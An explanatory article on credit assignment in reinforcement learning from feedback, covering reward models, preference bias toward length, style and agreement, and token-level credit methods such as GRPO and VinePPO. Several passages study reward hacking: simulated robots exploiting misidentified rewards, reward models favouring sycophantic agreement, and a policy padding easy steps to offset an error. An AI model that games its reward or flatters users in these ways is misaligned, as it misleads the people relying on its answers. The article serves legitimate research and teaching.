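# Evaluative and instructive feedback, and the credit assignment problem in reward learning

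## Two kinds of feedback and the problem of assigning credit

Evaluative feedback is a judgement of how good a learner's output was, such as a score, a pass or fail, or a vote for one answer over another. Instructive feedback specifies what the right output is. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number (the reward) and changes its behaviour to receive more reward. The distinction now matters to anyone who trains a chatbot, because developers rely heavily on evaluative feedback in the later stages of training, and each piece of it carries rather little information. A teacher who writes "4 out of 10" on an essay has graded it without pointing to anything in it. Working out which parts of the essay led to the 4 is what researchers call the credit assignment problem.

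### Evaluation and instruction

The usual statement of the distinction comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which separates the two kinds by what the feedback depends on. Purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action the learner took. It measures how good that action was, but not whether it was the best or the worst one available. Purely instructive feedback gives the correct action, regardless of which action the learner took. If the learner produces an output y, evaluative feedback is a number f(y), while instructive feedback is a target y* that is the same for any y. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answers, uses instructive feedback.

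Sutton and Barto's simplest setting is a row of slot machines. Suppose a gambler faces ten of them, pulls the lever on the third and wins 5. The payout is evaluative feedback. It covers only the lever the gambler pulled, so the gambler has to try other levers and compare the payouts to find out whether a better one exists. If a mechanic who has seen inside the machines says that the eighth pays best, that is instructive feedback, and it would be the same whichever lever the gambler had pulled. Barto's article *Reinforcement Learning* adds that a reward does not directly show the learner how to change its actions. Here, a payout of 5 does not show the gambler which way to move along the row.

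Early researchers used both kinds of feedback to teach one task, balancing a pole hinged to a moving cart. As Sutton and Barto recount, Widrow and Smith in 1964 used supervised learning, which assumed a teacher who could already balance the pole. Michie and Chambers in 1968 gave their program only a failure signal, sent when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track. This is much easier for the teacher, since anybody can see that a pole has fallen. But the signal comes after a long series of pushes to the left and right, and the push that caused the failure may have come much earlier.

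### The credit assignment problem

Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem in 1961, in "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". He asked how a learner that has succeeded at a long task should divide the credit among the choices it made. Sutton and Barto regard every method in their book as, in a sense, an attempt to solve this problem.

One crude answer is to credit every move. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a machine called MENACE that learned noughts and crosses. It had a matchbox for each position, containing beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. To choose a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added or removed beads for the moves played, depending on the result. A win therefore made the poor moves in that game more likely to be chosen again, along with the good ones. The scheme can still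 work because, over many games, good moves appear in wins more often than poor ones.

Later writers split Minsky's problem in two. Tavakoli's 2021 doctoral thesis, *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, defines the temporal problem as assigning credit for the outcome of a sequence to the actions in it, and the structural problem as assigning credit for the outcome of one action to the components or internal decisions that went into it. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) pairs each problem with its best-known algorithm. For the temporal problem, this is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction by comparing it with the one made a moment later. For the structural problem, it is backpropagation, which traces an error in a neural network's output back through the network's connections. When a written answer is judged, the temporal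 question is which step went wrong, and the structural question is which feature of the text, such as its arithmetic, tone or length, led to the judgement.

In principle, a learner can recover quite a lot from scores alone. Sutton and Barto consider a team of learners who all receive the same reward. Each member contributes one component of the joint action, so the noise created by the others largely hides its own effect on the reward. To learn, each member must keep varying what it does and remember its own recent action, so that it can repeat that action more often when the reward is high and less often when it is low. Over many trials, the correlation between one member's choices and the team's reward becomes detectable. Williams proved in 1992 that a network of simple random units learning in this way improves the average reward of the whole network. However, Sutton and Barto note that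 backpropagation is considerably faster in practice.

Thousands of scores on varied attempts can locate a fault that one score cannot, but a learner may not be able to make that many attempts. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the feedback in most decision problems as noisy, delayed and carrying little or no information about causes, which makes it hard to tell whether a good outcome came from luck or from good choices.

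### How developers train language models from preferences

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and one complete output to a prompt is a response.

The recipe that was standard when ChatGPT appeared had three steps, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out with figures from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of that period:

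1. Developers train the model on about 10,000 examples of prompts with good answers, mostly written by people. This is instructive feedback.
2. People look at pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. From these choices developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a score, so that the chosen responses come out higher than the rejected ones. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts here.
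3. The policy writes responses to prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each response, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started.

In the third step, the reward covers the whole response, however many tokens it contains. Lambert compares this to the slot-machine problem, treating the complete response as one pull of the lever.

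Developers accept such a coarse signal because it is easier to collect than the alternative. As Lambert explains in the chapter on preference data, both people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. But the signal leaves out some of what the annotators know. In early work at Anthropic, annotators recorded on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one response, but the researchers kept only which response was better when they trained the reward model.

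Many recipes have since added a stage in which an automatic check, for instance of the final answer to a mathematics problem, replaces the reward model. This removes a source of error in the score, but the model still receives only one score for the whole response. Some 2026 recipes also return to instructive feedback at the end through distillation, which trains one model to match another's next-token probabilities. Lambert reports that the developers of Kimi K3 used nine specialist models as teachers in this way, and that laboratories are far from unanimous about the technique.

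Training from preferences thus raises the credit assignment problem twice. The reward model has to infer from people's choices which features made them prefer one response to another. The policy then has to learn from the reward model's score which tokens to change.

### One wrong answer and six ways to respond to it

A small example will serve from here on. A school buys 17 boxes of 6 pens, uses 30 pens and shares the rest equally among 8 classes. How many pens does each class get? The model's response has three steps:

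17 × 6 = 112  
112 − 30 = 82  
82 ÷ 8 = 10.25

The right answer is 9. Only the multiplication is wrong, since 17 × 6 is 102, not 112. The subtraction and division follow correctly from that mistake.

Suppose a teacher gives this response a score of 0. It would have received the same score if the multiplication had been right and the subtraction wrong, or if the 30 pens had been left out. The score does not show where the error is, why it is an error, or what should replace it. The error is in the first step. Ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 42, which makes 102, so the first step should give 102 and the later steps should give 72 and 9. The table shows how much of this information each kind of feedback supplies.

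| Feedback | What the teacher provides | Where | Why | What instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | no | no | no |
| Preference | "The other response is better." | no | no | no |
| Mark | A cross beside the first step | yes | no | no |
| Correction | 17 × 6 = 102; 102 − 30 = 72; 72 ÷ 8 = 9 | by comparison | no | yes |
| Critique | "17 × 6 is 102, because 60 + 42 = 102. Your later steps were right for the number you had." | yes | yes | partly |
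| Demonstration | "The 30 pens are 5 boxes, so 12 boxes remain. 12 × 6 = 72, and 72 ÷ 8 = 9." | no | no | yes |

Whether the response is preferred depends on what it is compared with. It loses to a correct solution, but it would probably beat a response that forgets the 30 pens and answers 112 ÷ 8 = 14. The reward model would then learn to score one wrong answer above another. Lambert treats this as normal, saying that the chosen answer in a pair is often better only relative to the alternative shown, and that a model can still learn from the comparison.

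Even with the correction, finding the fault takes work, because all three steps differ from the original although only one was at fault. Someone or something has to recognise that the 72 and the 9 result from the 102.

The demonstration has the opposite weakness. It reaches 9 by a valid method that never multiplies 17 by 6, so comparing it with the response does not show where the learner went wrong. The teacher could have written it before seeing the response, and would have written the same thing for a learner who made a different mistake.

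Critiques vary the most in how much information they give. The one in the table identifies the step, gives a reason and corrects the wrong number, leaving the learner to redo the rest. A critique such as "Check your arithmetic" adds very little to the 0.

### Where the kinds overlap

Few of these are pure cases in Sutton and Barto's sense. A mark is more precise than a score, but it is still evaluative because it judges something the learner wrote without supplying a replacement. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback by its intent (to evaluate, to instruct or to describe) and, separately, by the size of what it refers to, which for text can range from a single token, through a sentence or reasoning step, to a whole task. Moving from a score to a mark changes the size but not the intent. The paper also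 classes comparisons as evaluative.

A correction is instructive because it shows better work, but it also depends on the learner's attempt. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration as behaviour from an expert's policy, which does not start from any particular attempt. It defines a correction as a change to a stretch of the learner's own behaviour, and the result only has to be better than the original. A teacher who fixed the multiplication but left the 82 and the 10.25 unchanged would have given a correction under this definition, as long as the teacher preferred the result.

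The term "instructive feedback" is not used consistently in the literature. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) uses it as another name for corrective feedback and takes it to imply that the learner's action was wrong. Here the term covers any information about what the right output is, including corrections and also demonstrations, which don't imply that the learner did anything wrong.

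People tend to mix kinds of feedback when they can say whatever they like. In an experiment in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 teacher-learner pairs played ten games while the teacher sent written messages. An automatic classifier found evaluative messages in 63% of the games, descriptive ones (statements about which features are good or bad) in 34%, and direct instructions in only 6%. The authors find the last figure reasonable because putting the best course of action into words was harder than describing what to look for. Teachers started with descriptions and moved to evaluation as the learner's scores improved. In the pens problem, a descriptive message might be "each class must get a whole number of pens". That rules out 10.25 and every other fractional answer, but the learner still has to find the mistake in the multiplication.

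## What a reward model learns from a preference

Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in many ways, and a preference label does not record which difference decided the choice. Training a reward model on such labels spreads the credit over all the differences, sometimes including ones that did not affect the choice.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models connect scores to choices through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

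P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies the formula as the binary logit model that economists use for choices between two options. When the person chose A, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

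loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that reduces this loss fastest. Differentiating gives that direction as

(1 − σ(r(A) − r(B))) × (∇r(A) − ∇r(B))

where ∇r is the change in parameters that raises a score fastest. Each step therefore pushes A's score up relative to B's. The factor in front is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person did not make, and it sets the size of the step.

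| Lead of the chosen response | Probability of the person's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training on a preference pair changes the reward model a lot if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, but hardly at all if it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

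The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 fit a label as well as scores of 103 and 101. In robotics, r is often a sum over the steps of a trajectory, so the label constrains the difference between two totals but not how each total is divided among the steps. Rawat adds that comparisons identify even these differences only for the kinds of response that people compared.

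### One pair, three explanations

Suppose a person compares the faulty answer to the pens problem, which ended in 10.25, with one that reaches 9, uses more words and opens with a courteous sentence. The person cares only about the arithmetic and prefers the second answer.

To see what a reward model can learn from this, imagine a very simple one that adds up three features, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent:

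r = c × correct + l × longer + p × polite

The preferred answer is correct, longer and politer, and the faulty one has none of these features, so the preferred answer's score is higher by c + l + p, the sum of the weights on correctness, length and politeness. A lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, whichever of the weights is 2 while the others are 0, so "correct", "longer" and "politer" explain the label equally well. If all three weights start at zero, the gradient raises them equally, and each is 0.67 when the lead reaches 2.

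As a result, the model misjudges another pair, in which one answer is short, blunt and correct and the other is long, courteous and wrong. It scores the first 0.67 and the second 1.33, which gives the correct answer only a 0.34 probability of being preferred. The model favours the wrong answer by about two to one, even though the person it learned from cared only about the arithmetic.

A real reward model is a neural network and has no such list of features, but the same ambiguity applies to whatever features it computes internally. The credit also need not be divided equally. If the difference in length were 3 in the example and the other two differences were 1, the weight on length would grow three times as fast as the others, and length would account for nine elevenths of the lead. So a feature that the network represents strongly can get most of the credit over one it represents weakly,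 regardless of which one the person had in mind.

### When further pairs separate the features

Suppose the same person labels the second pair and picks the short, blunt, correct answer. The model had given that choice a probability of 0.34, so the gradient weight is 0.66, and the step raises c while lowering l and p. With enough training on both pairs, the sum of l and p goes to zero and c accounts for the whole difference in reward between the answers in each pair.

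The two pairs still constrain only the sum of the weights on length and courtesy, because these traits have appeared together both times, so l = 3 with p = −3 would fit as well as two zeros. Separating them takes a third pair, such as a long, blunt answer against a short, courteous one. Determining all three weights requires pairs that differ in three independent ways, so a million copies of the first pair would leave the weights as undetermined as a single copy does.

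Real preference data include pairs in which the preferred answer is not the longer one, but often not many. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measured this in data for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. In one dataset, the preferred answers came from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. The preferred answer was longer in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters, so always choosing the longer answer would match 82% of the labels. In a preference mix made for the Olmo 2 model, the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters, so length would predict the labels poorly.

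A reward model can also learn weaker associations. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model whose only input was this feature would score the structured response 0.64 higher. Some of that difference may be deserved, since people may like lists, or the people and models that write lists may also write better answers. We can't tell which from the labels alone.

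### Simulated robots that learned the wrong reward

In the first systematic study of the problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used simulated robot tasks with a known true reward: moving the tip of an arm to a target, bringing a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated trajectories by mixing varying amounts of random action into an expert controller, then compared every pair among 324 of them. This gave 52,326 preferences, all labelled correctly using the true reward. They trained a reward model on these preferences, tested it on 1,770 new pairs, and then used it to train a policy for a million steps.

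| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward was higher for the failed behaviour than for the successful one, so bad luck in training the policies does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under it, while the expert policy scored 124.

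In the robot feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. On that approach, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position fall together, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The reward model learned to give higher reward as the signed difference fell, and the robot learned to carry the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher reward in the data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

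These problems did not show up in test accuracy, because the test pairs contained the same coincidences as the training pairs. They appeared when the policy produced behaviour unlike anything in either set.

Tien and colleagues also hid the causal features from the reward model, namely how much food was on the spoon or in the mouth. Feeding success dropped to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward reached 99% with the same restricted view. The reward model had instead credited features it could observe, such as the position of the spoon and the angle of a joint. Similarly, a language reward model that cannot check a multiplication can still detect that an answer is long and sounds confident.

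These networks were small, with a few dozen inputs, so their success rates can't be used to predict results for chatbots. The study does show that misattribution can persist even with perfect labels and high test accuracy.

### Length, style and agreement in language reward models

Researchers have since listed many features that language reward models may credit by mistake. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) mentions length and polite phrasing, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. To show that a reward model rewards such a feature itself, an experimenter needs responses that differ in that feature and little else.

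Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs by having a language model rewrite answers to add length, list structure, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness. A second rewrite then removed the added feature, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three votes per pair. The tested models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases overall, and reward models' choices differed in more than 50% of cases for vagueness and jargon. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

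Structure was an exception. Reward models favoured it about as much as people did, so the credit assigned to it was largely correct. The comparison with people is a useful check on this line of research, because a model's preference for lists is an error only where people don't share it.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the pens problem. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers collected a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477. A sound reward model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. None of the five reward models they tested did. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually picked the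 correct answer when it was padded, because it was rewarding the padding. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the bias toward length, erred in the opposite direction and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one.

Similarly, hedging the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

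Agreement with the user is a harder case. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. They could evidently detect the right answer, but sometimes gave more weight to agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took prompts in which a user states a false belief and, for each, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models they tested gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

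This may not be misattribution. If people do vote for answers that flatter their beliefs, a reward model that scores agreement highly has learned their preference correctly, and the problem is in the votes. In the paired rewrites of Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, which supports this reading. But a person who mistakenly believes the user's claim may vote for the agreeing answer because it seems true. The answer then both agrees with the user and seems true to the voter, and the reward model again can't distinguish the two from the labels.

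### More data, better pairs and separate scores

One could argue that these problems come from poor datasets, and that more labels, better-chosen pairs or a separate score for each quality would fix them. The evidence for these three proposals differs a good deal.

More labels of the same kind help somewhat. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues raised the number of preferences from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, and success rose from 6% to 44% to 60%. Itch scratching stayed between 0 and 1% throughout. Results were better for a simulated running robot, where the reward learned from either of the two larger datasets roughly agreed with the true one. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the model's inputs. They also tried collecting labels during training, adding trajectories from the latest policy over 50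 rounds of retraining. The policies still performed badly, even though the reward model's test error was again low.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can explain the same preference data, however large the sample. More data also reproduce any bias in people's choices. Shapira and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a reward model that can fit it perfectly, the reward favours agreement whenever people's choices between agreeing and correcting responses favour agreement on average. This average is taken over log-odds, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. For example, if 60% of people prefer the agreeing response in each of nine comparisons and only 1% do in a tenth, the reward slightly favours correction.

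Choosing the training pairs more carefully has worked better. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the training data, rewrote the rejected response to include an unwanted feature, and trained the reward models further on the result. In the pens problem, this would mean adding long, courteous, wrong answers and marking them as rejected. Conflict with human judgement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of gains on vagueness and jargon, and general accuracy hardly changed. Length improved by only 3.4 points, while structure and flattery got slightly worse because the new pairs made the models favour them less than people do.

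New pairs may not be necessary. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) gave existing preference pairs more or less weight according to their measured effect on benchmark results. Their reward model gained 14.2 percentage points on the hard part of the RM-Bench test, where the better response has the plainer style (*BiasReducer*, 2026), while overall accuracy on the test held steady. The pairs that separate style from correctness must therefore have already been in the data, outnumbered by the others. However, the reweighting made the model worse on some safety questions, which Wang et al. traced to a small class of training pairs.

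All of these fixes require naming the unwanted feature first, and credit removed from one feature can shift to a related one. Lamparth and colleagues showed this by subtracting a length penalty from a reward model's score while training a small Llama model. Average responses shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither figure. This is probably because hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already give higher scores to confident answers.

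They also proved that checks on a fixed set of responses can miss such a shift, even when the checker knows the true reward of every response. To catch it, a check has to include responses from policies trained before and after the repair, and track the features nobody was trying to change. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed reported all of this. Those repairs may have worked, but a better benchmark score is weak evidence of success.

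The last proposal is to judge each quality separately. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a general-purpose language model list the differences between two responses, write weighted criteria that fit those differences, and give a verdict from −2 to 2 on each. The system then takes a weighted average of the verdicts. Suppose the short, blunt, correct answer gets 2 for arithmetic and −2 for courtesy against its long, courteous, wrong rival. If arithmetic has a weight of 3 and courtesy a weight of 1, the correct answer wins by 1. With equal weights, the two answers tie. The trade-off is now visible, but somebody still has to set it. Jia and colleagues report better results than single-score reward models on four benchmarks, and gains when they trained policies with the system. The system also replaces the trained scorer with a general-purpose model, so the improvement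 can't be credited to the separate verdicts alone.

Separate scores extract more information from each comparison. If people label arithmetic and courtesy separately, the long, courteous, wrong answer loses on one and wins on the other, so a single pair distinguishes the two. A written comment can go further and name the feature that mattered, as Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. But some ambiguity remains within the arithmetic labels. If correct solutions in the data are usually longer, a scorer trained on those labels can still learn to reward length instead of good arithmetic. And a low arithmetic score for the answer 10.25 applies to the whole response and doesn't identify the line that contains 112.

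## Spreading one score over a whole response

Even a perfectly accurate reward model would give a finished response only one score. The training algorithm has to use that score to adjust the probability of every token, so it needs a rule for dividing the credit among them. One popular rule gives every token the same share, while others estimate how much each token contributed to the score.

### The policy gradient

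Most of these algorithms follow the policy gradient, which is the change in the policy's parameters that raises the expected reward fastest:

gradient = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, aₜ is the next token, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave it. E is an average over responses sampled from the policy. The ∇ term is the change in parameters that makes the token more likely. A is the advantage, which is how much higher the final reward is, on average, after this token than after a token sampled from the policy at that point. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

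Nobody knows the true advantages, so each algorithm has to estimate them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the policy write a group of G responses to the same prompt. Response i then gets the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

and so does every token in it. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. The usual alternative was a second network, about as large as the policy, that predicts the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* objects to its cost in memory and computation, and to the difficulty of training it when only the last token receives a score. The uniform rule is still in use. *OR Else* (2026) replaces GRPO's loss function but keeps one advantage for all the tokens in a response.

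### How sound steps share the blame

Suppose the policy writes five answers to the pens problem. Three reach 9 and score 1. The other two contain the line 17 × 6 = 112, end in 10.25 and score 0. The mean is 0.6, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.4 and each wrong one −0.6. (Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.49 would make these 0.82 and −1.22.) In each wrong answer, the −0.6 applies to 82 and 10.25 as well as to the faulty 112, so the update also discourages a correct subtraction and a correct division.

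Errors can be rewarded in the same way. A response that computed 17 × 6 = 112 and then 112 − 30 = 72 would reach 9 by making two mistakes, and GRPO would reinforce both.

Over many responses, these misplaced updates cancel out. Suppose each number is a single token, and after "112 − 30 =" the policy writes 82 with probability 0.95 and 83 with probability 0.05. Both lead to a wrong final answer, so both get −0.6. But the probabilities must sum to 1, so making 83 less likely makes 82 more likely. Language models compute probabilities from raw scores called logits. When the policy writes 82, the update lowers the logit of 82 by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. When it writes 83, the update raises the logit of 82 by 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The increase is 19 times as large as the decrease but happens 1/19 as often, so the average change is zero.

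The updates at the multiplication add up instead. Writing 102 has an advantage of 0.4 and writing 112 has an advantage of −0.6, so both updates make 102 more likely relative to 112. If the policy writes 102 60% of the time, the logit of 102 rises by 0.24 on average. Michie's matchboxes relied on the same effect.

The cancellation holds only on average, though. In about nine out of ten groups with two wrong answers of this kind, both answers contain 82 and neither contains 83, so the update from such a group makes the correct subtraction less likely.

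### Long responses and uniform groups

Longer responses need more samples for the errors to cancel, because every token adds a random change to the update but only a few tokens affect the outcome. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) measured how much each reasoning step changed a model's chance of solving competition mathematics problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. If one token decides the outcome and the random changes are independent, lengthening the response from 500 tokens to 20,000 makes the variance of the update about 40 times as large and adds no signal.

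Such lengths are now common. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for school mathematics, 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems, and 131,000 for a software agent working over about 64 turns. Zhang finds uniform credit workable for single responses but much less so for agents, which act in several turns, each followed by a reply from a website, program or other environment. An agent's pivotal choice of tool gets the same credit as routine formatting. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single response.

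GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same score, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. This happens when a question is too easy or too hard for the policy. Suppose all five answers to the pens problem are wrong, one because of a multiplication error and four because they ignore the 30 pens. The first is closer to a correct solution, but it gets the same score as the other four.

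In the original version of GRPO, nearly uniform groups cause a different problem, which Lambert discusses among the biases of the advantage calculation. If only one of 64 responses is right, its reward is 0.98 above the mean, but the standard deviation is only 0.12. Dividing the first by the second gives an advantage of 7.9, so a single lucky success can have a large effect.

### Predicting the reward from an unfinished response

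A value function, V(s), gives the average final reward the policy would get by continuing from the unfinished response s. The advantage of a token is the value after it minus the value before it, plus any reward received at that token. If the policy solves the pens problem 60% of the time and fails only at the multiplication, the value is 0.6 before that step, 1 after 102 and 0 after 112. The 112 gets an advantage of −0.6. The 82 and the 10.25 get 0, because the response was already certain to fail. So a correct value function could locate the error from a single response.

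Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from each point in a response. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested such a network on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They estimated the true value at each step by having the policy finish the response 256 times from that point and averaging the results. Early in training, few of the network's predictions were within 0.05 of this estimate, and the share never rose above 65%. For most of training, the network picked the best of five possible next steps about as often as chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response. The researchers suspect that it had memorised how responses begin and generalised poorly to the more varied later steps.

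The network explained 70 to 90% of the variance in rewards but was still poor at telling one step from another, a problem that this standard measure of fit had not revealed. Similarly, reward models with high test accuracy can still credit the wrong features.

Their replacement, VinePPO, drops the network and estimates values by sampling:

V̂(s) = (1/K) × the sum of the rewards of K continuations from s

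Returning to an earlier point is easy with text, because the unfinished response can be fed back into the model. A robot would need some way to restore its surroundings to their earlier state. VinePPO uses nine continuations per reasoning step and gives all the tokens in a step the same advantage. An estimate of the chance of success from nine continuations is unbiased but noisy, with a standard error of 0.17 when the true chance is 0.5.

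VinePPO reached higher final accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods, with two models and on both school and competition mathematics. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the total time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger. Using nine continuations worked better than using three or one. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so these results are good evidence that better credit assignment caused the gain over PPO.

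Developers can also use continuations to label steps, then train a process reward model on those labels to score each step of a response. Zhang credits Math-Shepherd with the first version, which marks a step as correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. OmegaPRM does the same with a more efficient search. Neither needs people to label the steps, but unlike human labels, these measure the chance of success from each step onward, and the error is where that chance drops. In the pens problem, continuations fail after the 112, so the first step is labelled wrong. They also fail after 112 − 30 = 82, so that step is labelled wrong too, even though the subtraction is sound.

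These labels also depend on the policy. If the policy usually corrects multiplication errors, the 112 will look nearly harmless. A correct step will look like a mistake if the policy can't build on it.

*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that uses step scores. This version normalises the scores across the group and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A policy might then offset the low score of an error by adding easy, high-scoring steps. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, guards against this by using the lowest of the future step scores instead of their sum.

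### Dividing up the reward model's score

Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, so other methods try to get token credit from the reward model that developers already have. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much information the network takes from each token. Its method, Attention Based Credit, takes the last layer's weights from when the model computes its score, and divides the score among the tokens in proportion to them. If the 112 had 30% of the attention in a response that scored −2, it would receive −0.6.

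They compared this with the usual single reward at the end of the response and with a control that spread the reward evenly over the tokens.

| Average reward during training | Single reward at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly produced most of the improvement, even though an even spread carries no information about which tokens mattered. The film reviews are better evidence that attention helps. When the researchers forced those reviews to be longer, up to 160 tokens, training with a single final reward often became unstable, while every method that spread the reward, including the even spread, remained stable.

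Attention weights are never negative, so all the tokens in a response receive credit of the same sign. In a wrong answer to the pens problem, the correct subtraction would still be penalized, though perhaps less.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, get positive and negative credits from the same response by applying the reward model to each successive prefix, meaning the response up to a given token. A token's reward is the change in score when it is added:

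rₜ = R(prompt, tokens up to t) − R(prompt, tokens up to t − 1)

The table shows this for the pens problem, using invented scores for each line instead of each token. Reward model A can check a multiplication. Reward model B can't, but it gives low scores to fractions of a pen.

| Text so far | Score from A | Reward for the line | Score from B | Reward for the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2 | | 0.2 | |
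| … 17 × 6 = 112 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| … 112 − 30 = 82 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| … 82 ÷ 8 = 10.25 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Total | | −1.7 | | −1.7 |

Both models give the finished response −1.5. With model A, RED locates the error. With model B, it rewards the faulty multiplication and puts the entire penalty on a correct division, because that is where the fraction appears. PPO's advantages also include later rewards, so some of the −2.2 would still reach the first line.

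The rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the question alone. The question's score is the same for every response, so subtracting it changes neither the ranking of responses nor the best possible policy. Attention Based Credit also leaves the best policy unchanged. These methods can still improve how quickly and reliably training approaches that policy.

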